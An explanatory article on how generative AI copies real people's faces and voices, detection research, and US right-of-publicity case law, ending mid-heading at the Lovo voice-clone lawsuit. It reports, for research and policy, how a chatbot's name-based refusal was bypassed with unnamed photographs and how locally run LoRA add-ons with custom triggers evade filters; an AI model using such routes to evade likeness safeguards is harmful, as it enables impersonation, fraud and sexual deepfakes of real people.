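# Protecting a Person's Face, Voice and Identity from Imitation by Generative AI

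## What is a likeness, and how does a generative model copy one?

Generative AI models can produce pictures, videos or sound recordings of a real person doing or saying things they never did or said. Forged photographs and paid impersonators are much older than AI, but they took skill, money or a convincing double. A user can now get a similar result from a typed sentence, one photograph or a few seconds of speech. Legislators, judges and AI companies are working out who may make such copies, for what purposes, and what the person imitated can do about them.

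A user might ask a video model for a fifteen-second clip of a well-known actor, identified by name, recommending a brand of headphones. Four parties have a stake in the result. The actor has not been asked and will probably be the last to learn of the video. The user knows what the video is for. The model's developer sees the typed request and any attached photograph, provided that the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer could refuse the request but usually cannot tell whether the actor agreed. The platform where the user posts the video sees only the finished file.

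A person's *likeness* consists of the features by which others recognise them, chiefly the face and voice. *Identity* is broader and includes anything that points to one individual, such as a name or catchphrase, even when no face is shown. *Style* is a manner of working, such as a painter's brushwork or a comedian's timing, which other people can adopt without presenting themselves as its originator. A *digital replica* is a realistic computer-made version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance in something that person did not perform, though each statute that uses the term has its own definition. The headphone video would be a digital replica, but a different performer delivering the same lines with similar timing would not be.

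### The kinds of harm

Actors sell endorsements. Here the headphone company gets one for free, and the actor loses a fee and perhaps a contract with a rival brand. In the US, this kind of case typically falls under the right of publicity, a mostly state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity.

Deception also harms people who believe the copy. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio used ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month, and earned $150 for the work, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 note by the law firm Wiley, lists fraud, consumer confusion and reputational damage among the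 risks to businesses when outsiders imitate their executives.

A sexual image of a real person can humiliate them even if it is labelled "AI-generated" and no one is fooled. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

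Even if the headphone video were clearly labelled as synthetic, lost the actor no work and showed the actor in a good light, many people would still object because someone else is deciding what the actor's face does. There is less evidence on this loss of control. *When voices can be cloned*, a 2026 paper about singers, reviews brain studies in which people process their own voice differently from other voices, as something closely tied to the self. Those studies did not test cloning, so they make the objection plausible but do not measure the harm.

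A remedy for one of these harms may not address the others. A label deals with deception but not humiliation. A licence fee replaces lost income but does little for someone who would have refused permission at any price.

### Copying from a name

Text-to-image models train on huge collections of captioned pictures. If enough captions pair a name with the same face, a user can generate that face by typing the name alone.

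Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many pictures of a person must be in the training data before a model can copy their likeness. They studied three versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model. Training a new model for every possible number of pictures would have cost millions of dollars, so they compared people who already appeared in the training data different numbers of times. They counted the pictures of each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, generated 1,000 pictures of each person, and looked for the count at which resemblance jumped. This was between 234 and 527 pictures, depending on the model and the group. The content of the pictures also mattered. One celebrity appeared in 706 pictures but alone in only six, and the model copied her badly. These models are old, and the method works only where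 the training data are public, so the figures don't show how many pictures current systems need. They do suggest why copying from training data mainly threatens people who are already famous.

Checks on uploaded photographs cannot stop a user who types only a name, and the person cannot withhold pictures the model has already learned from. A developer can refuse prompts that contain the name, but a filter may miss other spellings. Verma and colleagues found 172 training pictures of one actress under "Thandiwe Newton" and 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". The model represents the two spellings almost identically, so a filter that listed only one would let a user generate the same face with the other.

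### Copying from a photograph or recording

A user can also supply the likeness as a photograph along with the request. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into extraction and injection. In extraction, an identity encoder, a network already trained on many faces, turns the photograph into a list of numbers describing whose face it is. In injection, the generator takes in that list with the text prompt and uses both to guide each step as it turns random noise into a picture. The generator's weights don't change, and the person need not have appeared in its training data, so a private individual is as easy to copy as a film star.

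*FaceSnap* (2026) is a method that produces consistent portraits from a single reference image, with no further training. Consumer products have also improved. In early testing for Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, the image model that OpenAI released in September 2026 was much better than its predecessor at keeping people looking like themselves.

Some models can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model that does this with three seconds. In listening tests of another system, *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), ratings of similarity to the speaker fell only from 4.02 to 3.87 when the sample shrank from six seconds to two. But the recording has to be reasonably clean. With *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, background noise 12 decibels below the speech made the model skip 29–49% of the words.

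Blocking a person's name does not stop users from copying that person's face from an uploaded photograph. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) set out to make synthetic pictures of 100 celebrities with ChatGPT. It refused when they gave a name, but usually complied when they uploaded a photograph without one and asked for the same person in a new pose. It still refused for a few faces, including Tom Hanks's, so it seems to have checked more than the typed name. The researchers replaced those celebrities with others. To prevent this kind of copying, a developer has to examine the uploaded face or voice itself, or require proof that the person it belongs to agreed.

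### Copying by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The usual method for copying a face is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small extra matrices added to its layers. This produces an add-on that lets the model generate images of one particular person, and the user can share it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, making one requires as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

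This route avoids every safeguard on a developer's own servers, because the user downloads an open model and runs it at home, where nobody reads the prompt or inspects the output. Searching for names does not reliably find the add-ons, because each one responds to a trigger word that its maker chooses. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) trained add-ons on 19 to 46 web photographs of each of 19 public figures, then made matching versions from the same pictures with a different trigger. The copying can still be stopped by the site that hosts the add-on or the platform that receives the finished picture or video. The hosting sites' terms already forbade many of the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

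People can also try to protect themselves by altering their photographs before posting them, but Xiong and colleagues report that alterations designed to disrupt fine-tuning work much less well against identity encoders.

### When do two samples show the same person?

A developer that wants to check an uploaded face needs a way to compare it with others. The standard tool is the identity embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that an identity encoder extracts. A network converts each face or voice into such a list, and its training pushes samples from one person close together and samples from different people apart. Barrington and colleagues used 192 numbers per voice. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

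$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the length of each list, so only direction counts. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the two samples are more likely to come from the same person.

In a made-up example with only three numbers per list, a photograph of the actor gives (2, 3, 6), a frame from the headphone video gives (6, −2, 3), and a photograph of an unrelated lookalike gives (6, −3, 2). Each list has length 7, because the squares of its numbers add up to 49. Multiplying the actor's numbers by the matching numbers for the video frame and adding the results gives 12 − 6 + 18 = 24. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 49, gives a similarity of about 0.49. The same calculation for the actor and the lookalike gives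 (12 − 9 + 12)/49 = 15/49, or about 0.31. With a threshold of 0.4, the system matches the video to the actor but not the lookalike. At 0.3 it matches both, so it wrongly flags the lookalike's own photographs as copies of the actor. At 0.5 it matches neither, so it misses the video.

Engineers have to choose the threshold, since the arithmetic doesn't determine it. They usually score many pairs of photographs of different people and set the threshold so that only a chosen share, the false match rate, is wrongly accepted as matches. Some genuine pairs, which show the same person, are then rejected. With ordinary photographs that share can be small. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, reports that the best face recognisers reject under 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%.

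However, a threshold that works under one set of conditions may not work under another. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined four thresholds that researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021. These accepted about the intended 1% of pairs of different people when software first aligned and cropped each face, but 2.3–5.4% when the recogniser received the whole photograph. The meaning of a voice similarity score also depends on the test. When Barrington and colleagues paired each speaker with the most similar-sounding other person in their collection, the average similarity was 0.6. *Alania-2*'s clones scored 0.56 against the real speaker with five seconds of audio and 0.64–0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. The two tests are not comparable, so a score of 0.6 can describe two different people in one and a usable clone in the other.

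Embeddings also only approximate human perception, while a likeness is defined by what people recognise. The approximation looks fairly good for faces. Verma and colleagues had 15 people rate how closely generated pictures resembled real celebrities, and the ratings correlated with the embedding scores at 0.85. Voices call for more caution. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared voice-cloning systems on eighteen automatic measures, which ranked the systems differently than human listeners did.

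### How well people recognise copies

Barrington and colleagues tested separately whether cloned voices sound like the people they copy and whether they sound real. They cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, using each speaker's answers to just two prompts. In one experiment, 304 listeners who did not know that AI was involved heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, they said "same" about 80% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median listener said "same" in only 11% of trials, so the listeners were not just giving that answer to every pair. In another experiment, 300 people judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

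In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned voices using around four minutes of source speech. Listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time, compared with 62% for real voices, a difference that was not statistically significant. The listeners did not know the speakers, and a spouse or colleague might be better at telling a clone from the real voice.

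Knowing a person's face helps less than one would expect in telling real pictures of them from synthetic ones. Kramer and colleagues showed 115 people real and synthetic pictures of celebrities, with the name above each, and overall accuracy was 52%, no better than guessing. Viewers who knew a face well were better at accepting genuine photographs of it but, if anything, slightly worse at catching synthetic ones. Placing two genuine photographs beside the picture being judged raised accuracy only to 58%.

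Silent video has reached a similar point. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, silent five-second clips of a person speaking. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. That is better than guessing, since they called only 24% of the real clips fake. But one generator built its clips from a single frame of real footage, and viewers called only 25.2% of those fake, about the same rate as for real clips. An advertisement with a soundtrack may be easier to identify as fake, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone.

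Practice improves people's ability to detect synthetic voices modestly at best. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged voice clips from 138 systems and learned the answer after each one. Accuracy was 67.0% over players' first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than fifteen, though people who played more may have been better to begin with. In a 2026 experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

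Müller and Choong also compared their results with those from a 2021 run of the same game. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, although it was only 61.3% for fakes from commercial services. Accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, meaning that players more often mistook real voices for fakes.

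## What did courts protect before generative AI?

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The judges found no right that the company had violated. The state legislature created one the next year, in what became sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. As Rosenthal and Werbin recount, the statute barred the use of a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

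New York called this a right of privacy. It suited Roberson, who had never wanted the attention, but athletes and film stars usually objected to unauthorised advertisements because they had not been paid. Over the following ninety years, US courts developed a separate right to address that complaint.

### A right that can be sold

The right of publicity got its name in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had contracts with baseball players that gave it the exclusive use of their photographs to sell gum. It alleged that Topps knew of these contracts and used the players' pictures anyway, often after persuading the players to sign with Topps as well. Topps replied that a player had only a personal right not to have his feelings hurt, and that because he could not transfer that right, Haelan had bought only a promise not to sue.

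In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), a majority of the federal appeals court in New York held that a person has a right in the publicity value of their photograph, separate from the right of privacy. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that the person can grant this right "in gross", meaning without also transferring a business. He reasoned that famous people are seldom upset to appear in advertisements but would be very upset to stop earning money from them, and that an advertiser will pay little for a face that its competitors can also use. The right therefore had to be exclusive, and its buyer had to be able to enforce it.

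No player was a party to the case. Under Frank's ruling, Haelan could stop Topps from using a player's photograph even if the player had later agreed to the use.

Frank, a federal judge, was predicting how New York's own courts would rule, and for a while some of them agreed with him. The New York Appellate Division's *Lombardo v. Doyle* (1977), about the bandleader Guy Lombardo, treated a public personality as property, distinct from the statutory right that protects feelings. But in 1984 the state's highest court rejected that view in *Stephano v. News Group Publications*, holding that living New Yorkers have only the statutory right. The *New York* page of the Right of Publicity Roadmap, an online guide to state law, still lists no separate right created by judges. Frank's idea gained more acceptance in other states, above all California.

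The Supreme Court took up the right of publicity in 1977, in a case about a human cannonball. Hugo Zacchini's act, in which a cannon shot him into a net some 200 feet away, lasted about 15 seconds. He asked a television reporter at an Ohio county fair not to film it. The reporter came back the next day and filmed the whole act, and the station showed it on the evening news. Ohio's highest court agreed that Zacchini had a right of publicity but thought the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, protected the broadcast.

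In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. It held that a state may make a broadcaster pay for showing a performer's entire act, because people who can watch it free on television are less likely to pay to see it live. The majority compared the right to patents and copyright, which reward effort so that people will make more of what the public enjoys. It also thought the burden on speech was small, since Zacchini wanted payment for the broadcast and had not tried to prevent it. Justice Powell, writing for three of the dissenters, doubted that anyone could say what an "entire act" was, since the run-up to the cannon shot might have lasted several minutes. He feared that an unsure editor would drop the footage. He would have asked what the station used the film for.

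*Zacchini* gives only partial support to someone suing over a digital replica. The station broadcast a real performance, whereas a replica shows one that never happened. The majority also pointed out that Zacchini did not claim a right to stop the station from staging its own cannonball act. A studio that generates a singer's performance to avoid hiring the singer does similar economic damage, but it does not take an existing performance.

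### Two singers and a robot

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a Ford commercial, but her manager said no. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Several people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her record, and many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler. The agency had a licence for the song and never used Midler's name or picture.

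Copyright did not protect Midler's voice, because it covers recordings and compositions and allows others to imitate the sound of a recording. California's publicity statute did not apply either. It covers a person's "voice", but the commercial used the voice of Hedwig, her imitator, and the court read "likeness" to mean a visual image. Judge Noonan's opinion in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) relied instead on common law, the law that judges develop case by case. It held that a seller commits a wrong in California by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Noonan reasoned that a voice identifies a person as surely as a face does, and that the agency would not have asked for Midler, or worked so hard to copy her, if her voice had been worth nothing. Midler eventually received $400,000, according to *Right to Publicity*, a University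 of Oregon course page.

Tom Waits refused to do any commercials and said publicly that musicians who made them damaged their artistic integrity. In 1988, the agency Tracy-Locke made a radio advertisement for Frito-Lay's Doritos inspired by "Step Right Up", a Waits song that makes fun of salesmen. It hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. According to *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the agency's producer became nervous and recorded a safer version with another singer. A lawyer warned of a possible lawsuit, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's version.

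The defendants argued that they had copied only Waits's style, which the law does not protect. The Ninth Circuit accepted the distinction between style and voice but thought the jury had applied it properly. The trial judge had told jurors that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe he was singing, and that merely being reminded of him was not enough. The appeals court also refused to limit the right to superstars, and approved an instruction that a voice is widely known if many people across a fairly large area know it.

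The jury's award also shows that the two rights had not separated as cleanly as Frank suggested. Of the $375,000 in compensation for the voice claim, only $100,000 was for the market price of Waits's services. Another $75,000 was for damage to his goodwill and future earning power, and $200,000 was for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings. The jury added $2 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld all of this but struck out a further $100,000, awarded under a federal statute, because it duplicated damages already awarded.

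Most people could not meet the *Midler* standard. *Voice Misappropriation in California*, by the law firm McPherson LLP, describes a case over a song in which only a woman's grandsons and three other relatives could identify her voice. The trial court found that the voice was neither distinctive nor widely known, and had no commercial value.

The same appeals court gave the broadest protection in a case about a robot. Samsung ran a series of magazine advertisements set in the twenty-first century, each with a joke about what would still be around. One showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery beside the letter board from *Wheel of Fortune*, with a caption calling the programme the longest-running game show of 2012. Vanna White, the show's hostess, had not agreed to the advertisement, though other celebrities in the series had agreed to theirs and were paid.

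Judge Goodwin's majority opinion in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992) held that a mechanical robot was not White's "likeness" under the statute, but that she could still sue at common law because Samsung might have appropriated her identity by other means. Goodwin wrote that if judges listed nine forbidden methods, a clever advertiser would find a tenth. The most famous people would then have the least protection, because they are the easiest to evoke without a name or a face. The court rejected Samsung's parody defence because the advertisement's main message was to buy a video recorder. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

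The full court declined to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* in 1993, and Judge Kozinski dissented. He argued that the majority had made it unlawful for an advertiser merely to remind the public of a celebrity. Nobody would think of White without the game board, he reasoned, but everyone would if even a monkey in a wig stood beside it. In his view, the ruling therefore gave her a monopoly on a job, not just a right to her own appearance. He objected that, unlike copyright, the new right had no fair use exception and did not leave ideas free. Because a parody of a film has to evoke its actors, each of them could block a joke that copyright law allows. Kozinski also objected that the right crossed state lines, since someone making an advertisement in Florida could owe money to a Californian they had never heard of.

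Goodwin was right that a fixed list invites evasion. But the court in *Waits* had approved a jury instruction that reminding listeners of the singer was not enough for liability, and the Samsung advertisement could hardly have done more than remind viewers of White. Kozinski's objection matters more now that users can ask an AI model for "a game-show hostess robot". A developer that tried to block everything *White* might cover would have to refuse pictures that show nobody's face.

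### What a claimant has to prove

A Californian can sue under the statute, at common law, or both. The common-law claim has four elements, which Goodwin took from an earlier case brought by Clint Eastwood:

1. The defendant used the claimant's identity.
2. The defendant appropriated the claimant's name or likeness to its own advantage, "commercially or otherwise". After *White*, other ways of evoking the person also count.
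3. The claimant did not consent.
4. The claimant suffered injury as a result.

California's *Civil Code section 3344* covers less but provides more generous compensation. The defendant must have knowingly used the person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on or in goods, or to advertise or sell something. A successful claimant receives actual losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits the defendant made from the use. The loser pays the winner's legal fees, so a weak claim is risky to bring. News, public affairs, sports coverage and political campaigns are exempt. Since January 2026, a defendant ordered by a court to take material down has had two business days to comply unless the order sets another deadline.

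In New York, using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent is a misdemeanour under section 50 of the *N.Y. Civ. Rights Law*. Section 51, *Action for injunction and for damages*, lets the person sue to stop the use and recover damages for the injury. The legislature added voice to section 51 in 1995 and to section 50 in an amendment of April 2024.

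| | California section 3344 | California common law | New York sections 50 and 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features covered | Name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness | Identity, however evoked | Name, portrait, picture, likeness, voice |
| Sound-alikes | Not covered, after *Midler* | Covered if a seller deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice | Not mentioned |
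| Knowing use | Required | Not generally required, though *Midler* concerned deliberate imitation | Relevant only to extra, punitive-style damages in the civil claim |
| Purpose | On or in goods, or for advertising or selling | The defendant's advantage, commercial or not | Advertising or trade |
| Consent | Prior | Any | Written |

The actor in the invented headphone advertisement would have a good case over the face in either state. The case over the voice is less certain under section 3344. Noonan read "voice" as the claimant's own, so the statute did not cover an imitation by another singer. A cloned voice fits neither description well. Software derives it from the actor's recordings without another person speaking or singing, but the actor never spoke the words. Some California legislators want to settle the point with a bill specifying that "voice" and "likeness" in section 3344 include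 a digital replica, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026).

The knowledge requirement in section 3344 could also matter. A user who types an actor's name knows whose face will appear, but a company that asks for "a warm, trustworthy man in his fifties" does not, even if the result is recognisable. The company's lack of knowledge could defeat a claim under section 3344, but perhaps not one at common law. Kozinski complained that the common law could cover even accidental resemblance.

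The purpose requirement excludes some of the worst uses. Someone who posts a sexual deepfake on a forum for free isn't using it to advertise or sell anything, so section 3344 does not apply, and New York's section 51 probably doesn't either. A Californian has a stronger argument under the common law, which covers uses made "commercially or otherwise."

### When is a depiction free speech?

Films, books, drawings and games also depict real people for profit, and a rule that treated them all as advertisements would end unauthorised biography. In 2001 the California Supreme Court devised a test to separate protected works from unprotected ones in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup*. Saderup, an artist, had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the picture as prints and on T-shirts. The company that owned the dead comedians' publicity rights sued him.

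The court borrowed from copyright's fair use doctrine. Under its *transformative use test*, the First Amendment protects a work that uses the celebrity's likeness as one of its raw materials and adds significant expression of its own, but not a work that is mainly a literal depiction of the celebrity. The work's quality doesn't matter, nor does whether it is high or low art. In a close case, judges also ask whether the work's market value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it comes from something else, such as the artist's reputation, the work is normally protected. Saderup lost because his skill, which nobody disputed, had gone into making an accurate picture of the Stooges. The court contrasted his work with Andy Warhol's silkscreens of film stars, which may comment on celebrity itself.

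Two years later the same court applied the test to a comic book. In *Winter v. DC Comics*, the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, who both had albinism and long white hair, sued over a series featuring half-human, half-worm villains named Johnny and Edgar Autumn. The names and hair made the reference obvious, but the Winters lost because the artists had turned them into fanciful characters in a larger story, and the comic would not have satisfied a fan who wanted a picture of the brothers.

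Electronic Arts sold a college football video game whose players had no names but closely matched real athletes. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), a former Rutgers quarterback, Ryan Hart, pointed to an avatar with his jersey number, build, hair and accessories. The federal appeals court covering New Jersey adopted California's test and ruled for Hart. Users could edit the avatar, but the majority did not think this transformed the likeness the company had supplied. Weeks later the Ninth Circuit reached the same result for another quarterback, Sam Keller, stressing that the game recreated him doing what had made him famous. Each court split two to one. The majorities focused on whether the game had transformed the individual athlete's likeness, while the dissenting judges wanted to weigh the whole game, including its thousands of players, its stadiums and the choices it gave users.

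Suppose a user makes two works with an image and video model and sells both online. The first is a photorealistic two-minute scene in which the headphone actor, with a copied face and cloned voice, plays the kind of detective that made the actor famous. The second is a drawing of the same actor as a sagging shop mannequin with an enormous jaw and a price tag hanging from every tooth. The drawing is a joke about how many products the actor endorses.

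The scene would probably fail the test. Its script and set are original, but the football game also had plenty of original material, and both show a realistic version of a person doing their usual work. The effort spent making the copy convincing would not help, just as Saderup's skill at drawing did not help him. The drawing would probably pass because it uses the actor's features to comment on the actor. But *White* suggests that the parody defence would fail if a headphone company put the same drawing in an advertisement.

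A realistic replica in an unfamiliar role is much harder to judge. If a user casts the copied actor as a corrupt president in a political satire, the face is copied exactly but everything around it is new. A judge who follows the *Hart* majority will look mainly at the face, while a judge who follows the dissents will look at the satire. A 2018 California appeal gives some support to the second approach. Olivia de Havilland sued over a television series in which another actress played her realistically. She lost, and the court found the portrayal transformative. If realism alone defeated a work, few biographical films could survive a legal challenge. But an actress who plays a star brings her own face and performance to the part. A replica also copies the star's face, which the court in de Havilland's case did not have to consider.

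The test also presupposes that someone made creative choices, but it doesn't specify whose choices count. A user may type ten words and leave the model to supply the lighting, dialogue and camera movement. *Hart* suggests that a company cannot escape liability by pointing to changes its users might make, but Electronic Arts had built Hart's avatar itself and included it in the game. A general-purpose model comes with no finished replica of anyone and generates one only when a user asks.

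The copyright idea behind the test has also shifted. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a licence for one of Warhol's portraits of Prince, holding that new expression or meaning does not by itself justify a use with much the same commercial purpose as the original photograph. The ruling concerned copyright and did not overrule *Comedy III*, but it makes Warhol's work a less reliable example of what the test protects. Not every state uses the test. In 2003, the same year as *Winter*, Missouri's highest court instead asked whether the main purpose of using a person's name was to exploit its commercial value, and it let the hockey player Tony Twist pursue a claim over a comic-book gangster who shared his name.

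### Why have the right at all?

Judges have given several reasons for the right of publicity, and these reasons support different rights. The oldest is privacy: people should be able to decide how others use their face and voice because misuse humiliates them or makes them seem to stand for something they reject. This explains Waits's award for hurt feelings better than any theory about money does. It also protects people whose identity has no commercial value. But a right based on a person's feelings should belong only to that person. In *Lombardo*, New York's Appellate Division described the statutory right this way, as one that nobody can transfer and that ends at death. Such a right is hard to reconcile with a market in exclusive licences.

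The labour argument, which the majority accepted in *Zacchini*, is that performers earn their fame. It works well for a human cannonball act that a family had performed for fifty years, but less well for faces, which are mostly inherited. Kozinski pointed out that writers, directors and producers may have created a celebrity's persona, and the legal scholar Michael Madow argued in 1993 that audiences and the media also help to make a star's image. Goodwin's opinion in *White* further weakens the labour argument, since it protects fame whether it came from rare ability or dumb luck. It is also doubtful that people need the right as an incentive. Actors and athletes already earn money from acting and sport, so it's hard to believe that many would give up without a right to block imitations like the robot in *White*.

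A further reason is to prevent deception, such as making the public believe that Waits recommends corn chips when he doesn't. Stacey Dogan and Mark Lemley argued in 2006 that courts should take more guidance from trademark law, which is concerned with what consumers believe. That would give the right a natural limit, because an advertisement that misleads nobody about an endorsement would usually be lawful. But a clear label could then defeat the claim of someone who simply doesn't want to be in the advertisement. The federal law on false endorsement, part of the Lanham Act, can also be hard for less famous people to use. In the 2025 case *Lehrman v. Lovo*, voice actors lost their trademark claims over AI clones because their voices served as tools of their trade rather than as brands, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2025).

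Critics argue that the right has so many justifications that courts can always find one for extending it, and that this restricts speech. The decisions offer some support for this view, since courts extended protection from photographs to a real performance, then to an imitated voice, then to a robot. Defenders can answer that *Midler*, *Waits* and *White* all concerned advertisements, where the speaker wants to sell something and can hire somebody else. Kozinski did not accept that this settled the matter, since *Saturday Night Live* also uses celebrities to make money. The defenders' answer is stronger for *Midler* and *Waits*, where the advertisers set out to get a particular voice after the singer, or the singer's manager, had turned down commercial work, and weakest for *White*, where the joke depended on the robot not being Vanna White.

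Another criticism, which starts with *Haelan*, is that if publicity is property that its owner can sell outright, someone else can end up controlling a person's face. Jennifer Rothman, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the right, observes that aspiring musicians, actors and models routinely sign away their publicity rights, sometimes forever, to get an agent, a record deal or a part. The California committee quoted that warning in its analysis of SB 1111. When Rothman published it in 2018, a company that held such a contract was mostly limited to reusing photographs and recordings it already had. With a generative model, it can now produce performances that the person never gave and might have refused.

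Frank would answer that a performer who cannot promise exclusivity has little to sell. That justifies an exclusive licence for one product for a few years, but not obviously a permanent transfer of all rights to the performer's identity. Rothman has argued for limits on what people can give up. California has made some vaguely worded replica clauses in performers' contracts unenforceable.

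## How have courts treated AI copies of voices and faces?

The main US rulings on AI copies come from the opening stage of a lawsuit, when a judge assumes the claimant's account is true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy. These rulings help show which laws cover a cloned voice or a swapped face. Courts decide later whether a company actually copied someone, and several of the best-known disputes ended before any court did so.

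### Two voices bought on Fiverr

In October 2019, an anonymous user of Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, asked Linnea Sage, a New York voice actor, to read test scripts for radio advertisements. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the user said they would stay inside the company and so would "not require rights of any sort". She received $400. In May 2020, another anonymous user paid Paul Lehrman, also a New York voice actor, $1,200 for recordings for "research purposes". Lehrman had first asked for and received a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for any other project.

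The actors allege that both strangers worked for Lovo, a company that sells a text-to-speech subscription. As Judge J. Paul Oetken recounts in *Opinion and Order* (2025), Sage and Lehrman found out in 2023, when they heard a podcast narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. The narrator was "Kyle Snow", a voice in Lovo's catalogue, which also included "Sally Coleman", who sounded like Sage. Lovo had played Sage's real recording next to the clone in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, with full permission. It also said that the voices had sold badly and that it had removed them, but the actors say both stayed available.

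Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, an AI voice company, in Manhattan federal court in May 2024. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss, throwing out most of the federal claims but allowing several under New York law to proceed.

### Why the trademark and copyright claims mostly failed

A false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act requires a "mark", meaning something that shows buyers who made or sponsored a product. Lovo argued that a voice could never be a mark and that the actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments, but he found that the actors' voices were the product itself and not a mark, because clients paid Lehrman and Sage for the sound of their reading. He compared the case to an earlier one about a calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. Everyone recognised Ruth, but the appeals court held that the pictures showed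 what was in the calendar and did not show who had made or sponsored it.

Oetken also worried that the actors' theory would let Lehrman sue a new voice actor who naturally sounded like him, because the Lanham Act does not require any intent to copy. Trademark owners can also transfer their rights. Jacques Cousteau assigned his to the Cousteau Society, which later used them to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business.

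These are good reasons for caution, but as a result, federal law gives actors some protection when a company fakes their endorsement and much less when it sells a substitute for their work, which is the threat most voice actors face.

The false advertising claim failed partly because Lovo told customers that the voices were clones of real people. Lovo also told them that they were getting full commercial rights, but Oetken held that a false statement about licensing does not concern the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of a product, which is all that this part of the Lanham Act covers.

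As in *Midler*, copyright law did not stop the imitation. Oetken dismissed the copyright claim over the output of Lovo's software because it generated new sentences and did not reuse the sounds in the actors' recordings. The claim that Lovo had helped its customers infringe failed for the same reason.

Sage's claim over the investor pitch survived because Lovo had played part of her actual recording. Lovo argued that Fiverr's terms had given it the copyright. But those terms make an exception for voice-overs and require buyers to pay extra for commercial or broadcast use. Lovo conceded that it had not paid extra.

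The actors also claimed that Lovo had infringed their copyright by training its model on their recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because they never explained in their complaint, even in general terms, what training is or what it copies. He let them revise the claim, and they did. Lovo challenged the new version in September 2025 in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), and the actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen, replied in October with *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025). The claim matters because a clone seldom repeats a recording word for word, so training may be the only step at which copyright law applies.

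### What survived under New York law

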